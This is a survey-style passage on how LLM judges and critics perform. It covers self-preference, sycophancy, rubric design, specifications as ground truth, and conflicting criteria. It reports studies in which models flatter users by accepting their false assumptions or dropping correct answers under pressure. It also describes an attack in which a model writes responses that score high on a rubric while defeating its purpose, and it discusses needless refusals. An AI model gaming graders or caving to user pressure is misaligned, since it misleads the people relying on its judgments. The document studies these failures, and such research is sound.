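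Researchers still disagree about whether judges favour their own work when it is unlabelled. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in unlabelled story selections after they adjusted for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded the two judges that barely distinguished between selections. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Wording and style may explain the difference, because the medical judges read prose while the story judges saw only selections from a fixed list.

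Self-preference cannot explain the leniency toward student feedback, because eight of the 14 critics had none of their own feedback in the labelled set. A broader preference for machine-written text could still contribute, but none of these experiments shows that familiarity makes a critic approve defective work from unrelated models.

### What the request takes for granted

Requests often contain assumptions that a critic may accept. For example, "Check this final version before we send it" implies that the work is nearly ready.

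Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far models go along with assumptions about facts. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. Judge models then estimated the probability that the user's prompt implied for the claim (v) and the probability that the response implied (c). For each claim, the researchers fitted the equation

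logit(c) = α + β × logit(v),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). The intercept α allows for the fact that some claims are more plausible than others. The Pander Score is 100 times the average β, so a score of 0 means that the user's apparent belief has no consistent effect on the response.

Some prompts were conversational, with the user asking about the claim, and others were instructional, with the user assigning a task that took the claim for granted. In one example, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The researchers kept only prompts in which accuracy clearly mattered, because following an assumption is often harmless. For example, someone who asks for debate points in favour of school uniforms doesn't need to be told that the case is disputed.

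All 18 models scored higher for instructions than for conversation. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 for conversation and 19 for instructions, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28 and 70. If a model starts out at 50% on a claim and the user's apparent belief changes from 20% to 80%, a score of 19 means the belief expressed in the response would move from about 43% to 57%. A score of 70 means it would move from about 27% to 73%.

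The size of the increase depends on which judge model interprets the text, but the direction is consistent. Grammar alone probably doesn't explain the increase. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) rewrote requests for relationship advice as statements, questions and commands, and found no systematic difference in sycophancy. The study covered only two models, and its automated scores often disagreed with human scores.

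A review prompt is also an instruction, so these results suggest that a critic may accept whatever the prompt implies about the work. The researchers didn't test reviews, though, and a neutral question such as "Is this good?" contains no clear claim for the critic to accept. The evidence is therefore strong for prompts that imply the work is acceptable, but weak for prompts that are only vague.

### When there is no user to please

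If sycophancy were the main reason for false approvals, removing the user should remove most of them.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) ran a similar test with eight models and multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question. The researchers then presented another model's argument for a different answer, either as a follow-up message from the user or alongside the original answer in a neutral comparison. The models adopted the new answer 56.1% of the time when it came from a user and 43.6% in the neutral comparison. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often in the neutral comparison.

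When the original answer was correct, the models abandoned it for a wrong one 45% of the time if a user objected and about 31% of the time in the neutral comparison. Removing the user therefore prevented roughly a third of these errors. The rest had some other cause, such as the models being unable to tell which argument was better. Pressure from a user can clearly have a large effect. When a user asserted a different answer without giving a reason, the models gave up a correct one 75.7% of the time. But the neutral comparison shows that models make many errors without that pressure.

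A critic can also receive information about the user indirectly, for example from an assistant's memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A critic that runs inside a personalised assistant may therefore be more lenient than the same model would be without the user's profile.

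Sycophancy toward a particular user cannot explain why the critics approved so many invalid items in the student feedback, because no user had expressed an opinion about it. A critic might still respond as if the person requesting the review hopes for good news, or training on conversations might produce a general habit of agreeing that carries over to reviews. But a general habit would not easily explain why some critics are too harsh, as GPT-4o was when it made final decisions on conference papers.

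Researchers could test the carry-over idea directly on the intermediate models that Yang and colleagues studied. Each version would review the same mixture of good and defective work, with no user opinion in the prompt. If false approvals rose with sycophancy from one stage to the next while the ability to detect faults stayed the same, that would be evidence of a shared cause.

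## What changes when the critic is given explicit criteria?

With explicit criteria, a critic's scores come closer to human scores, its verdicts depend less on the prompt's wording, and fewer of its errors are false approvals. There is less evidence that criteria help a critic notice faults it would otherwise miss. Much of the measured benefit comes from steadier scoring, a stricter threshold or a better match to the human scale.

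The best test keeps the critic and the outputs the same and changes only the criteria. Few experiments do this, because a more detailed prompt usually also adds worked examples or tells the critic how to reason.

### Removing the criteria

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) started with a full prompt and removed parts of it. The full prompt contained a reference answer and hand-written criteria, which named the quality to assess and described what each score meant. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B used these prompts to score responses from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark of nine kinds of task such as reasoning and tool use.

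The researchers had each critic score each response five times. They measured how well the average score correlated with human scores and how closely the five scores agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scoring.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o: correlation with people | GPT-4o: self-agreement | Llama 3.1: correlation with people | Llama 3.1: self-agreement |
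|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

When the critics had the reference but no longer had the criteria, their scores correlated less with people's scores, though the critics agreed with themselves as much as before. Extra randomness therefore cannot explain the drop. A change in leniency cannot easily explain it either, because adding a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Without the criteria, the critics were consistently measuring something further from what people had measured. This is the best evidence that criteria improve the judgment itself, though a closer match to human scores doesn't prove that a critic catches more individual defects.

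Criteria helped most when there was no reference answer. With a reference, they raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 and Llama's by 0.086. Without one, the gains were 0.151 and 0.235. A reference answer apparently gives the critic some of the same information as criteria, by showing what a good response contains. Critics that review new code or new reports usually have no reference, so they may gain more from criteria than GPT-4o and Llama did with a reference.

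Criteria that described only the lowest and highest of the five scores gave the best correlation with human ratings, slightly better than criteria that described all five.

Criteria also made GPT-4o's scores more consistent when it gave them without first writing out its reasoning. Removing the criteria in that case cut its self-agreement from 0.912 to 0.818, but made no difference when it wrote out its reasoning first. Both critics date from 2024, and Yamauchi and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

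### Fewer false approvals, more false rejections

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer critics, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The critics judged whether 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, were right. They could see the verified correct answer to each question.

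The base prompt contained a minimal instruction. A short version added more detailed instructions and four examples, and a long version added classification principles, a step-by-step reasoning procedure and more examples. Each critic used all three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 combinations.

Average accuracy was 96.5%, and changing the prompt typically moved it by only 0.4 percentage points. But false approvals fell from 81.3% of errors with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. Their share fell for nine of the ten models.

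The long prompt made the critics stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If accuracy was 96.5% under both prompts, the critics made 21 errors in 600 answers each time, and the long prompt cut false approvals from about 17 to 11 while raising false rejections from about 4 to 10. In the model that Thakur and colleagues used for trivia critics, this looks like a fall in P_+, the chance of approving by default, with little change in P_c, the chance of judging by the standard.

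Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because the extra detail hardly affects accuracy. That advice suits a benchmark, where the two kinds of error may matter equally. At a review gate, where a false approval usually does more harm, replacing six false approvals with six false rejections could be well worth the longer prompt.

The experiment left little room for detection to improve, because comparing an answer with the correct one is fairly easy. The labels also came partly from the critics. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed about an answer, the researchers used the majority verdict as the label, and they labeled only the other 47 answers by hand. A mistake shared by nearly all the critics would count as correct.

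In a second task, which had no correct answers, the same critics rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. The long prompt raised their agreement with human toxicity ratings from 0.910 to 0.941 (Krippendorff's alpha) but made almost no difference for sentiment. People also agreed with one another less about toxicity, so a detailed prompt may help more where the standard is less obvious. However, much of the improvement came from one rating scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Critics had overrated toxicity on that scale, and the longer prompts explained what its values meant.

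In the marking task, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Switching models changed the share of errors that were false approvals by an average of 23.2 percentage points, while switching prompts changed it by 18.1. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the share was at least 96.6% under every prompt. Detailed instructions may therefore fail to correct a model that strongly tends to approve work.

### Steadiness across prompts

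A verdict is hard to trust if a typing error in the prompt can change it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured this instability with a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and the properties of the exam questions from the same set of answers. They treated the quality of each output as the pupil's ability and different versions of the critic's prompt as the questions.

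The model gives the probability that a critic using prompt version p will rate an output at k or higher:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p × (θ − β_pk))).

θ is the output's estimated quality, and β_pk is the quality at which the critic has a 50% chance of giving at least k. The larger α_p is, the more sharply the critic separates outputs on either side of that threshold.

The researchers made four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then calculated two figures:

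- **C_V** measures how much these small edits matter. For each version, the researchers calculated how widely θ varied among outputs with the same rating. C_V is the standard deviation of that spread across the four versions, divided by its mean. Lower is steadier, and the researchers accept values up to 0.1.
- **ρ** is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between outputs instead of uncertainty in the estimates. The researchers accept values of at least 0.7.

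Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, rated chatbot replies for understandability, naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. The original prompt already defined each quality, so the experiment compared a general standard with a detailed one.

Detailed instructions lowered the average C_V for at least six of the seven critics, from 0.23 to 0.16 across those six. GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning made Llama 4 Maverick steadier on four of the five qualities but made GPT-4o mini less steady on all five.

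The extra detail left average ρ unchanged at 0.71, so it did not help the critics separate replies more sharply on their own scales. The critics' ρ rose to between 0.90 and 0.95 when they rated naturalness, coherence and engagingness on five points instead of three.

Choi and colleagues calculate both figures without human judgments, so neither measures accuracy, and a critic that consistently preferred bad replies could still get a high ρ. The result is compatible with the gains that Yamauchi and colleagues found, because they measured closeness to human scores and compared criteria with no criteria. They also measured consistency differently, by repeating the scoring with an identical prompt.

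Sensitivity to wording can also help identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan tested this in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), partly on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 output pairs from Zeng, Yu and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). In each pair, one output follows the instruction and the other does not, though it may look more appealing.

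Five open-weight models chose between the outputs under three sets of instructions. The standard instructions were to choose the better or correct response. The strict instructions added that a response with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose". The evidence-first instructions were to check facts and compliance before choosing. The researchers also swapped the order of the outputs.

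They then combined three warning signs into a risk score for each verdict:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3).

Each z is a percentile between 0 and 1. z_U is high when the panel has no clear preference, z_C when individual critics are uncertain or disagree with the others, and z_S when changes in wording or order alter the critics' choices. For one pair where the panel chose the wrong output, the values were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 0.794.

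Under the standard instructions, the panel's majority vote was wrong for 37.1% of all pairs and for 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The method needs no human labels, so a team could use it to decide which verdicts a person should check. The other two signs account for part of the benefit, since the method also beat simpler measures of uncertainty on two benchmarks where the researchers had not varied the prompt. Ba and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the three wordings, so their experiment doesn't establish whether strict or evidence-first instructions produce better verdicts.

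### General and specific criteria

A criterion that every output meets gives the critic no way to tell good from bad. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how specific criteria need to be by giving several Qwen models four kinds of instruction for judging medical answers from HealthBench:

- no rubric, only a request for a single score
- five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
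- 37 narrower criteria, each shared by many questions
- criteria that physicians had written for the particular question

Each critic judged a good and a bad answer to the same question. When it had a rubric, it decided separately whether each answer met each criterion, and an answer's score was the total points for the criteria it met. The critics preferred the good answer most often with the question-specific criteria, and more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. When the criteria were coarser, the critics often decided that both answers met them, so there were many ties.

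The way Dhole and Agichtein made the bad answers probably exaggerates this advantage. Physicians wrote the good answers. A Qwen model wrote the bad ones, answering the question while following criteria taken from unrelated questions. Its answers were likely to lack what the question needed, which is what question-specific criteria check. The experiment is good evidence that such criteria detect missing content, but weaker evidence that they detect subtle errors in an answer that otherwise fits the question. Without a rubric, the critic was also prompted for one overall score instead of many yes-or-no decisions, so the form of the judgment changed along with the criteria.

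### Applying the same rubric in different ways

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared several ways of using a rubric that the critic already has. Their method, RULERS, has three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which the critic then uses for every text. This prevents the critic from reinterpreting the rubric each time.
2. The critic marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present. It also quotes evidence, and a program checks that each quotation appears where the critic says it does.
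3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the results to the human scale. This step is called calibration.

In the simplest alternative, the critic received the original rubric and gave one score. The researchers also calibrated these scores to find out how much calibration alone could achieve. The table shows how well GPT-4o mini's scores agreed with human scores, using a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large differences most.

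| Task | One score | One score, calibrated | RULERS | Share of the gain from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 33% |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 54% |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 36% |
| Text generated from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 56% |

Between a third and just over half of the improvement came from matching the human scale. Calibrating a single score mainly changes which number the critic gives to a certain level of quality, so it cannot reveal a fault the critic missed. The rest of the improvement could include better fault detection, but it could also arise because the checklist gives the calibration step several scores instead of one.

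Removing the fixed checklist lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07, and removing the quoted evidence lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, so it is unclear how much either stage contributes on its own.

A checklist without the other stages was not reliably better than a single score. CheckEval, an earlier method that turns criteria into checklist questions, agreed with people more closely than the single score in only nine of 16 combinations of task and model. On the essays by English learners, it did worse with all four models.

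RULERS also needs enough human scores. With 50 calibration examples instead of 200, its agreement on summaries was 0.281, compared with 0.362 for calibrated single scores. Hong and colleagues point out that a vague or incomplete rubric will probably produce a checklist with the same problems.

### Criteria written by models

Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried having models write them. One procedure starts with two outputs for the same request, one of which is already known to be better. A model proposes a criterion that the better output meets and the worse one violates. A critic then applies the criterion to each output without being told which is better. If the critic's verdicts don't reproduce the known preference, the procedure discards the criterion.

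One of the LLMBar pairs shows how this could work. The request was for an eight-character password, and the two outputs were "X7#hklzy", which has eight characters, and "hx3eLXPaPu", which has ten. A model might propose the criterion "has exactly eight characters", which would pass the test because only the first output meets it. "Is a password" would fail because both outputs meet it. But "contains a symbol" would also pass, although nobody asked for one. More outputs for the same request, such as an eight-character password with no symbol, would help expose this accidental criterion.

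The test also depends on the original preferences. If people chose an answer because it agreed with them, a criterion that rewards agreement will predict their choice and pass the test. Rubrics can reward agreement even without such preferences, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they asked Claude Opus to define supportiveness.

Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics written by a model with ones written by physicians. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions using several methods. In RubricRAG, the method the paper is named after, the model first saw physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. A separate critic then scored the same physician-written answers with each set of rubrics. The correlation in the table measures how closely the resulting ranking of answers matched the ranking from the physicians' rubrics.

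| How the rubric was written | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| With 20 random example rubrics | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| RubricRAG, without a reasoning step | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| By physicians | 1.000 | 0.366 |

Random examples brought the average score close to the physicians' level but hardly improved the ranking. The model seems to have learned from them how to allocate points more than what to look for. Examples from similar questions improved the ranking more. Fine-tuning made the rubrics' wording more like the physicians', but the rubrics were no more useful than those written with random examples.

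When Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics from the question alone, they lacked a close match for 56% of the physicians' criteria. RubricRAG reduced this to 41%, but its rubrics contained more repetition. One rubric had a criterion that rewarded advice to transfer a patient and another that penalised omitting that advice, so the same point counted twice.

A published example suggests why the first set of rubrics produced such low scores. Someone in labour at a small rural health post asked what to do if there were complications. The model's rubric had five criteria with positive points and five with negative points, but all five negative criteria described good behaviour. One took away four points if the answer "does not downplay the urgency" of complications.

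The rubric's positive criteria add up to 17 points and its negative ones to −17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero. The model began negative criteria with "Avoids", so a critic that followed the rubric literally would penalise safe advice. The instructions for writing rubrics may have caused this mistake, because they assigned negative points to "things a response MUST AVOID". The RubricRAG version for the same question made the mistake in only one of its five negative criteria.

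Physicians' rubrics are an imperfect standard too. For the same question, one criterion added seven points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, while another deducted ten for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Physicians' own answers earned an average of only about 37% of the available points under these rubrics, so a critic that applied them faithfully with a pass mark of 50% would fail the average physician's answer.

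## How can a written rule serve as ground truth for a critique?

If a critic reports that a passage breaks rule 4, anyone who has the rule and the passage can check whether that is true. The rule therefore serves as a reference answer, even for new work that nobody has marked. A critic that only calls a report "weak" gives an opinion, and a reader who disagrees can only answer with another opinion.

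### Rule, evidence and inference

A critique of this kind has three parts: a rule, evidence quoted from the work, and an inference that connects the two. Suppose rule 4 of a style guide is "Every figure in a report must cite a source that contains that figure." A report on city transport states that bus journeys rose 18% in 2025, and cites the transport authority's annual review. A critic might object as follows:

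- Rule: under rule 4, every figure must cite a source that contains it.
- Evidence: the report gives a rise of 18% and cites the annual review, but page 12 of the review gives a rise of 13%.
- Inference: the review does not contain the figure of 18%, so the sentence breaks rule 4.

Someone who knows nothing about buses can check this objection by looking up rule 4, finding the sentence in the report and reading the review. The objection fails if the style guide has no such rule, if the report never gives the figure, or if 18% appears somewhere else in the review. In that last case, both quotations would be genuine and only the inference would be wrong.

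This objection is easier to refute than to confirm, because a single "18%" for bus journeys anywhere in the review refutes it, while confirming it requires searching the whole document.

The check becomes harder if the review gives only the number of journeys, 50 million in 2024 and 59 million in 2025. That is a rise of 18%, but the review doesn't state that figure. Readers who agree on all these facts may still disagree about whether the review contains the figure, because it can be calculated from the two numbers. Only the rule's author can settle whether "contains" covers calculations. Careful wording can prevent many such disputes, but probably not all.

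### Whether the rule is a good one

Rule 4 determines whether a figure has a proper citation, but not whether the rule is worth having. A report can follow the rule while citing a false figure from an unreliable website, or break it by giving a correct figure without a citation. Judging the rule requires other evidence, such as whether reports that follow it contain fewer errors.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a critic that looks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. It may approve a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30. A rule that the reply must match the attached policy would make the error easy to show, because anyone could compare the two numbers. The rule would not settle whether 30 days is a fair limit.

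Agreement among critics doesn't show that a rule is good. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses designed to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model scored them, and a third, which did not see the scores, judged whether the high scorers defeated the purpose. The attack succeeded in 46.4% of attempts. Rewriting the criteria cut the success rate to 36.0%, but agreement among critics, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

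A rule can also be too coarse to separate better work from worse. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the critics marked every response as compliant.

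### From constitutions to grading standards

Developers first used written principles to train models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmful content and had a model use them to criticise and revise its own responses. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. They then prompt the model to identify ways in which its response was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, then rewrites its response as a warning.

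This critique contains evidence and an inference, but its rule is only a list of broad adjectives. The researchers read samples from their largest model and found the critiques sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals, and for large models, skipping the critique made little difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that written principles can steer training, but not that the critiques were correct. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc.

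Two years later, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion. They split OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and used a model to estimate the probability that each statement was true of a response. Further rules ranked combinations of these statements. For example, if a request called for a refusal, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above giving the user the forbidden content. The researchers then fitted weights to the probabilities so that the total reward reproduced this ranking.

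The resulting rule-based chatbot had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a chatbot trained on human safety ratings. This score combines the share of responses free of forbidden content with the share of acceptable requests that the chatbot did not refuse. All of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from about 15% of acceptable requests to 3%. The rule-based chatbot produced forbidden content in 2.7% of cases in this test, while the one trained on human ratings produced none.

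Mu and colleagues took the policy as given, so their results show how well a model can follow a policy but not whether the policy is right. In one of their examples, some human raters preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A rule that only required a hotline number would have the same fault.

*SpecEval* (2025) has since had models grade responses against the specifications published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient critic and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and each slightly favoured its own responses under its own company's document. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places these methods in a wider move from overall judgments to explicit criteria. It defines a rubric as verifiable, among other things, meaning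 that different evaluators can apply each criterion independently and get the same result. Specifications written to guide behaviour often don't meet that requirement.

### When critics interpret the same text differently

Zhang and colleagues measured how much critics agree when they apply such a document. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full Model Spec and 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Each critic labelled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

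Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of critics agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses. Critics flagging at random at these rates would agree slightly more than half the time, so the text clearly guided their verdicts but left a lot open to interpretation. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

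Ordinary requests would probably produce less disagreement than the scenarios the researchers generated, which force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. But when the researchers checked cases of disagreement, they found that most came from different interpretations of the text and few from oversights. Three of their examples go wrong at different points.

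A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The two critics, o3 and Claude, agreed that the curriculum left out both subjects but disagreed about whether the omission made it inaccurate. o3 approved the curriculum because nothing in it was false. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories breaks the requirement of factual accuracy.

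Another user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. o3 applied the section on regulated advice and failed the response for lacking a financial disclaimer. Claude treated the response as education and passed it. Here the dispute was about whether the rule applied at all.

The third user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal under a principle that lets the model push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude marked the refusal as a failure, citing an exception that lets users transform their own material. Both critics could quote a real passage, but they disagreed about which one took priority.

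General principles produce similar disagreement in everyday conversations. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an Anthropic constitution and had five open-weight models apply them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. Unanimity is a demanding measure, because one dissenting model breaks it, but that rule also seems hard to apply to a recipe or a piece of code.

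### Borrowing from the law

Courts face the same problem, and they limit it with shared conventions for reading statutes. He et al. turned 12 of these conventions into instructions for critics. One instruction was to interpret a rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to interpret it broadly, by its purpose. On each of the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the five critics disagreed most, or nearly most, without such an instruction. How much the conventions helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the "humanity's benefit" rule.

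The researchers also had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement. They simulated 12 interpreters by giving one critic each of the 12 conventions in turn, then calculated the entropy of the verdicts on each response. If p is the share of interpreters who find that the response complies, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when all 12 agree, 0.41 when one disagrees and 1 when they split evenly. The table gives averages over 5,000 conversations for three of the rules.

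| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

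Some of this improvement probably comes from the revised rule requiring less. A pancake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so under the original rule a literal critic would fail it and a critic who considered the rule's purpose would pass it. Under the revised rule, both would pass it. But they might still disagree about a response that described torture approvingly in one paragraph and critically in the next, and a response that described torture without comment would now pass. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

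The revised rule about threats to humanity looks hardly clearer than the original, yet the interpreters almost always agreed on whether responses complied with it. Entropy would be low whether they agreed that responses complied or agreed that they didn't, and they could all have departed from what the rule's author meant. He et al. likewise caution that consistency does not guarantee the rule-maker's intent.

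Rewriting a rule probably won't remove all need for interpretation. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that even a clearly stated principle can leave open which facts matter and how much weight it has against other principles. Razeghi recommends that AI systems or their trainers record why they put one principle above another, as judges do in written opinions, so that others can review the choice. A critic following this advice would state its interpretation of the rule alongside the quotation. In the home-school case, it would write "omitting an established theory counts as inaccurate", which whoever wrote the specification could then confirm or correct.

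### When criteria conflict

A harder problem arises when several reasonable principles apply and the best response depends on which comes first. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble sleeping. The three principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. A response that puts accuracy first may list alarming possible causes, while one that aims mainly to reduce anxiety may tell the user to relax.

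Sometimes no response can satisfy every rule. Zhang and colleagues found requests where answering would break OpenAI's safety rules and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". The critics' majority vote flagged the responses of all five OpenAI models in 0.7% of scenarios where the models responded in similar ways, and in 9.7% of those where they differed most. If varied responses all fail, the rules may conflict.

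Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a formal test for whether a rubric determines a winner. For each criterion k, let x_k be output A's score minus output B's, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The overall difference is

u(w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The rubric supports a verdict for A only if u(w) is above zero for every weighting it permits, and a verdict for B only if u(w) is below zero for every such weighting. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner.

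Suppose a rubric scores answers to "How can I get to campus?" on four criteria: naming two ways to travel, mentioning the cost, recommending one option, and using no more than 12 words. Response A meets only the first two, and Response B meets only the last two. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the high and low weights makes B win by the same margin. If the rubric permits both weightings, a critic that names a winner is relying on a priority that the rubric doesn't specify.

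Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench benchmark to measure how often critics do this. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple problems such as addition and unit conversion, compared on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the two answers were equal on every criterion. The other 1,345 were conflicts, in which each answer was better on at least one criterion.

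In the main test, the critics received a correct list showing which answer was better on each criterion, or that the two were equal, so they did not have to judge the answers themselves. The prompt gave no priority among the criteria, and its rule for that case was to reply "underdetermined" to every conflict. The critics were not allowed to invent weights or follow the majority of criteria.

All six critics, running without a reasoning step, handled every non-conflicting pair correctly. They still named winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts.

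| Critic | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Conflicts in which it chose the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| Phi-4 14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |

For the last column, the researchers ran the test again with the answers' positions swapped. In all 577 cases where a critic chose the same answer both times, that answer was better on more criteria, so the critics were behaving as if the forbidden majority rule applied. Many other choices depended on position. GLM-4 chose the same position in both runs for 766 of the conflicts.

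Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on, using every possible combination of results on the five criteria. The models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They were also right in all 3,402 judgments of non-conflicting pairs, so they were not simply declining to choose. All three were small or medium-sized open-weight models, and larger models may not make the same errors without reasoning.

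A more capable model can follow a decision rule more reliably, but it cannot discover a priority that nobody has set. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the actual text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, even though its own assessment of the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those judgments, it did not state the priority it had used. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

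If the verdict stated which criteria take priority, a reader could at least reject that priority. Otherwise, the reader sees only a list of criteria and a winner, and may wrongly assume that the criteria alone determine the winner.

### Stating the priority

A rubric's author can avoid many conflicts between rules by asking only for a list of the rules the work breaks. Each item on the list is true or false on its own, so the rules don't need to be prioritized. A verdict on the whole work requires a decision rule, even if it is only "fail the work if it breaks any rule". Mu and colleagues, for example, ranked the combinations of their yes-or-no statements in advance.

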